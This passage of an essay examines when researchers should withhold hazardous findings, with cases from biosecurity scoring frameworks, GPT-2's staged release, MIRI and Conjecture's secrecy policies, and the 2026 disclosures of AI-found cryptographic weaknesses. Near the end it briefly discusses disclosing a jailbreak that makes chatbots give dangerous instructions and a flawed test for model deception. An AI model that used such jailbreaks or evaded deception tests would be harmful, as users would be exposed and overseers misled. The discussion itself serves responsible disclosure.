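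Berns said there was no organisation willing to do the job, and here the team arranged for one before publication. The arrangement still relies on reviewers to recognise dishonest applicants and on approved readers not to share the files.

### What to weigh before disclosure

Lewis and colleagues set out what a scientist should consider before she releases a finding:

- **What it adds.** A finding is more hazardous if it gives people abilities they could not get from public sources, especially if it is the hardest missing piece of a larger puzzle.
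- **Who might misuse it.** A few sophisticated enemies may already know an easy result or soon discover it. Many unskilled ones might never get there alone.
- **What else they would need.** Information is more dangerous if it replaces money, equipment or skill that they lack.
- **How the risk will change.** A method that is too expensive to misuse today may soon be cheap.
- **Who could use it for protection.** The aim is to release it in the form that helps defenders most relative to attackers.

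They also advise caution when the size of the hazard is unclear, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. Their botulinum example shows that caution can do harm too. A practical compromise is to prioritize finding out how dangerous the result is.

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, turn similar questions into a procedure for the research organisation RAND. Researchers fill in a short form with their proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. They repeat both before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected. They score the likelihood and severity of misuse, each from 1 to 5. Managers use the two scores and the expected benefits to decide whether to publish everything, publish without the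 hazardous details, share the results only with selected people, or not do the research. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 would point to publishing without the methods.

Atanda and colleagues warn that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of misuse can fall into the same scoring band. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. They recommend separate calculations for unlikely catastrophes. RAND's managers also make the final decision themselves, although they can consult outside experts on difficult cases.

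An open notebook leaves little room to weigh the risks of publishing a result once the experiments begin. A chemist who follows Jean-Claude Bradley's rule and posts each result within hours can still ask before she starts who might misuse her kind of work and how much harm they could do. But she has no time to find out what a surprising result adds to the published literature, whether it supplies something missing from someone else's work, or whether defenders need it. She cannot choose a safer form of release either, because "no insider information" means leaving nothing out. Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours. If she kept an open notebook, she could meet that deadline and still have published the result before anyone read her message.

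A fixed delay of a few weeks would give her time to ask for advice. It would have to apply to every entry, because if only some were delayed, readers used to seeing results the same day might guess why.

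## Withholding AI results: GPT-2, MIRI, Conjecture and the 2026 cryptography findings

AI researchers who withhold a result may be worried about any of three hazards. The result could help someone misuse AI, for example to write convincing scams. It could help companies build more powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Or it could expose a weakness in systems that people already use, which attackers could exploit until somebody fixes it.

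How delay helps depends on what is being withheld. The owners of a vulnerable system can use the time to repair it, and people who expect misuse can prepare defences, such as software that detects machine-written text. But with a capability insight there is nothing to repair, so keeping it secret helps only if other researchers do not soon find it too and alignment research progresses in the meantime.

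Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reports that by 2018 some computer scientists had begun to doubt that they should publish everything. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted authors to publish potentially harmful findings together with ways to limit the harm. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought that in rare cases a paper should stay unpublished. Scharre gave the example of a harmful finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark accepted that selective secrecy would set research back but still thought it was worthwhile.

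### GPT-2, released in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, but few people had then seen a program write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions. It released the others later in order of size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

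| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI also gave the larger versions early to a few research partners, who studied how people might misuse them. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, describes staged release as a chance to see how people use a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. It also lists alternatives such as timed release, where researchers announce the date in advance, and evented release, where they wait for a trigger, such as news that another group is about to publish similar work.

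Other groups were working on copies. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had trained his own version of the largest model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his copy proved much weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-size model. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they argued that many other people could do the same. Anyone could now download a rough equivalent of GPT-2, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original.

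OpenAI withheld the trained GPT-2 model but published the paper, which gave others the method for rebuilding it and evidence that it was worth the money. Withholding the model could delay misuse by people without much money or skill, but it could not prevent it for long.

When OpenAI released the last and largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But its research partners found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which was not reliable enough to use alone. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave that text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Releasing the largest version therefore added little to the existing risk.

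The lack of evidence of misuse does not show that the delay prevented misuse. Spammers don't report their methods, so some misuse may have gone undetected, and GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth using. But the staged release gave OpenAI measurements from each model size before it decided on the next, which it would not have had if it had released every size in February or none at all.

### MIRI: secret unless there is a reason to publish

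In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" because it was worried that publishing could advance AI capabilities. Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication seemed likely to help safety.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that its research might produce ideas that would help others build powerful AI sooner. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to publish, and that they would save time by not explaining unfinished work to outsiders. MIRI's researchers needed a reason to release a result, the opposite of the rule for Jean-Claude Bradley's students, who recorded every experiment in their notebooks unless they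 had a compelling reason not to.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main work. Outsiders did not learn what the researchers had tried or where it failed, so another group with the same idea today could spend two years failing in the same way. By contrast, Polymath5's arguments stayed online after the project stalled.

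The failure does not prove that secrecy was a mistake, because the problem was hard and MIRI's earlier, published research had not solved alignment either. The unpublished work may also contain ideas that would have sped up AI. Nobody outside MIRI can tell, so it is difficult for others to learn from the policy, whether it was right or wrong.

Alignment researchers have proposed a rule of thumb for deciding which results of this kind to publish. It is based on a model in which alignment research has to reach one threshold before capabilities research reaches another, and nobody knows where the thresholds are. In this model, a result helps if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than research as a whole does. For example, if the rest of the world adds 10 units of alignment and 100 of capability in a year, a result that adds 1 unit of alignment and 8 of capability has a better ratio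 (0.125 against 0.1), so a researcher who follows the rule would publish it.

The rule can mislead a group whose other work is much safer than average. If the group's own results have already added 10 units of each, the totals are 20 and 110, a ratio of 0.182. Publishing the new result makes them 21 and 118, a slightly worse ratio of 0.178. Nobody can measure such units, so the arithmetic can't settle a real case, but it shows why a researcher should compare a result's two effects instead of suppressing everything that might help capabilities, which would include a large part of alignment research.

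### Conjecture: secret, private or public

Leahy then co-founded Conjecture, whose researchers later posted the interim report on sparse autoencoders. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal rules on secrecy so that others could hold the company to them, adopt them or suggest improvements. The rules cover only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. This includes faster ways to train a model, as well as Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else has already published, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique.

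Every project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it. A private one is open to named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at another safety organisation. Anyone may hear about a public project. If a new project could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities, it should start as secret.

Conjecture justifies the short lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping it, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, the chance is only 74%. With five people at 95% each, it is 77%.

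Leahy, as the "appointed infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret and private project and decided each project's status with its leader. Anyone could ask him to start a project as secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public was much harder, because it required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was still recruiting those people when it published the policy.

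Employees, including senior managers, would lose their jobs if they leaked a secret on purpose. The coordinator, or the next person in line if the coordinator was the suspect, would decide whether a leak was intentional. Honest mistakes would not normally lead to dismissal, because the company wanted people to report them quickly.

Staff were also to share secret and private information by word of mouth rather than in writing where possible. This makes leaks less likely, but it may leave no dated record of who had an idea first, and no notes from which a new colleague could learn what others have already tried.

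*Exfohazard* is a forum term for information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads. A related proposal, *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, asks researchers to keep quiet about an idea they heard in conversation if the person who told them thinks it dangerous, even if the listener finds the worry absurd. Otherwise people with different views of the risk would stop talking to each other. The duty lasts only until the listener would have learned the idea anyway, so someone who would have found it herself in a week has to keep quiet for only a week.

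One commenter replied that this was just ordinary confidentiality. But in research, confidentiality prevents a listener who thinks the idea is wrong from publishing a refutation. She would also find it hard to judge honestly when she would have thought of the idea on her own.

### Cryptography in 2026

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This gives the maker time to write and distribute a fix. A deadline discourages the maker from stalling. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days.

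Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a similar routine. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for proving that a digital message is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and nobody had deployed it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and alerted NIST's public mailing list. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

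Outsiders could check this result easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the discoverers of an attack that works from start to finish can share the code so anyone can confirm it. Subtler results need more expert attention. Anthropic published a second finding the same day, about a weakened version of a widely used cipher. The model took about a week to produce this finding, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

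Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect in the real world. The question was no longer hypothetical by 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

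A third case came between these two. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some quantum-resistant encryption. Rumours spread before publication. When a website for the new Cryptography Incident Review Group appeared, listing eminent members and promising a statement, people took it as a sign of disaster. The group's analysis, released alongside the findings, found no practical break in any deployed standard. Knodel wishes everyone had waited for it, but readers who saw that experts had convened, and didn't know why, had some reason to worry.

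| | HAWK, July | Lattice findings, November | Weaknesses in the joint statement, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical threat to systems in use | None, because nobody had deployed it | None found | Not immediate |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers, government and industry | Several cryptographers | US government |
| What the public got | Paper and working code | Findings and an outside assessment | Notice that weaknesses exist |

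The government wanted more than careful disclosure. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly out of fear that China could steal it. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies complied, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters all three had. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

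The same sources said the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, was considering further rules. These might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and might give the agency a first look at important findings. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide who sees such results and when.

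The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser distinguishes careful disclosure of a discovery from slowing discovery itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use and their owners need time to respond. But people trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so stopping those attempts would leave weaknesses for someone else to find. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

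Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser's argument about rivals making the discovery themselves. If American companies pause and others don't, the American companies lose their lead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. But her argument doesn't address the fear of theft, which a pause does, because nobody can steal an attack from a laboratory that hasn't found one. Companies could reduce that risk with better security, but they would have to be confident that it works against a foreign intelligence service.

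Partial disclosure also caused problems. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the government would not say which encryption was weak while the experts who could explain it stayed quiet. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's announcement on 2 December. But Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption, which was the purpose of the warning.

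### What secrecy does to judgement

Some of the sharpest criticism of secrecy comes from within alignment. One researcher joined the field convinced that it should keep dangerous ideas secret, but largely changed their mind after seeing how this worked in practice. The researcher now objects to habitual secrecy, but still thinks that someone who discovers how to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

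Keeping an idea secret prevents others from pointing out that it is wrong or that someone tried it years ago. Its inventor is unlikely to find out either, because someone who has decided not to pursue a dangerous idea has little reason to search the literature or run an experiment. The critic had often heard of ideas that would supposedly transform AI, and later discovered that they had been in published papers for years, with mixed results.

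Secrecy also rewards exaggeration. Somebody who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and no one can show that the idea is worthless. Managers can use the same claim to avoid explaining a decision. The critic would therefore accept a claim of danger only with strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper, works on real systems at scale, is not already known, and has no particular value for safety.

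The usual reply, as in the bird flu debate, is that publication cannot be undone. Conjecture's policy includes a "No take-back-sies" rule, under which staff should assume that anything public stays public forever. The critic's standard of evidence is also awkward to meet, because to show that a training method works at scale, somebody has to build the dangerous system and keep it secret during the tests.

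GPT-2 offers some evidence for each side. OpenAI's warning brought it enormous publicity, and many researchers accused it of exaggerating, much as the critic would expect. But staged release let those researchers check OpenAI's claim of danger, at first using a published paper and a small working model, and by November using the full model. It also let OpenAI stop before releasing a larger version, although that option lost most of its value once the Brown researchers had released their copy.

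MIRI's experience fits the criticism better. The people who chose the research direction were almost the only ones who could judge it, and they took about two years to report that it had failed. Outside readers might have seen the problem sooner, or they might have been just as hopeful. The work is still unpublished, so MIRI has avoided a step it couldn't reverse, but we don't know whether the work was worth protecting.

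At Conjecture, one person's worry was normally enough to make a project secret, while publishing it required many people's consent. This rule makes sense if leaks do much more harm than needless secrecy. But needless secrets, unlike leaks, go unnoticed, so the company could be far too cautious for years without finding out. It could test for this by asking a trusted outsider to review a random sample of old secrets and judge how many were dangerous.

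Soon after Conjecture posted its interim report on sparse autoencoders, other teams repeated the artificial test, and a member of one team found that the penalty was badly scaled. The mistake might have lasted much longer if the project had been secret. This example is weak evidence about dangerous results, since Conjecture had judged the report safe to post.

The reply about irreversibility is most convincing for the cryptography findings of December. If Anthropic and OpenAI published an attack on encryption in use, no later correction would protect the people it exposed. HAWK had no users, so publishing that result did little harm and let outsiders confirm it at once. For the restricted findings, the public has to rely on the companies and the government, and the NSA is not a neutral judge because it might want to exploit a weakness as well as repair it. A panel of independent cryptographers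 with access to the details could check the claims without publishing them, as the review group did for the lattice findings. Biologists now have a comparable arrangement for the restricted data on AI protein design.

### Who can fix it, and by when?

Coordinated disclosure depends on having someone to tell. Partnership on AI points out that a software flaw usually has an obvious owner, such as Microsoft or Apple, but that nobody owns the human tendency to believe a realistic fake video. A researcher could warn the people who build detectors, but somebody has to vet them because anyone can claim to build detectors. Looking for the right person may also reveal that the technology exists.

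Encryption falls between these cases. The new standards can replace the old ones because they rely on different mathematics, but no single company can install them everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Banks, governments and small websites will move at their own pace, so there is no clear date when the details become safe to publish.

In alignment, the routine fits best when a finding concerns a particular company's model. A researcher who discovers a jailbreak that makes one company's chatbot give dangerous instructions can tell the company, agree on a deadline, and publish once the company fixes the problem or the deadline passes. If the jailbreak works on every major chatbot, she has to tell several companies, and users remain exposed until the slowest one fixes it. If it also works on models that people have downloaded, no company can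 fix every copy, so a deadline will not make them safe.

The graduate student who found that a popular test for deception fails on long conversations has an easier decision. Companies can stop relying on the test as soon as they hear about the flaw. Her finding would give an attacker little help, while withholding it would leave developers with false confidence in their models, so giving the companies a few days' warning before she publishes is probably enough.

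This disclosure routine doesn't work for a capability insight, because the companies that could act on the information are the ones whose progress the researcher wants to slow. Telling them would cause the harm she wants to prevent, and there is no pending fix to set a publication date. If she keeps the result to herself, she may lose the credit when somebody else publishes it, which Partnership on AI lists among the problems that publication norms have to solve. She could protect her claim by posting a digital fingerprint of her write-up, a short code computed from the file. If she later releases the file, anyone can confirm that it existed when she posted the fingerprint.

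For results without a natural deadline, Partnership on AI suggests announcing a date for reconsidering whether to withhold them. On that date, the researcher can ask whether others have found the same thing, whether a defence exists and whether the danger still looks real. MIRI reported on its research after two years but left the results unpublished. With a fixed review date for each result, someone would at least have had to justify keeping it secret.

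Its white paper also makes six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its possible harms. Leaders should look for those harms earlier in a project and praise staff who find them. Conferences and journals should consider them in peer review and send risky papers through a separate process. Praise matters because a researcher who reports a danger in her own work may lose a publication as a result. But praising her for the claim alone gives her a reason to exaggerate, so someone she trusts needs to check the result.
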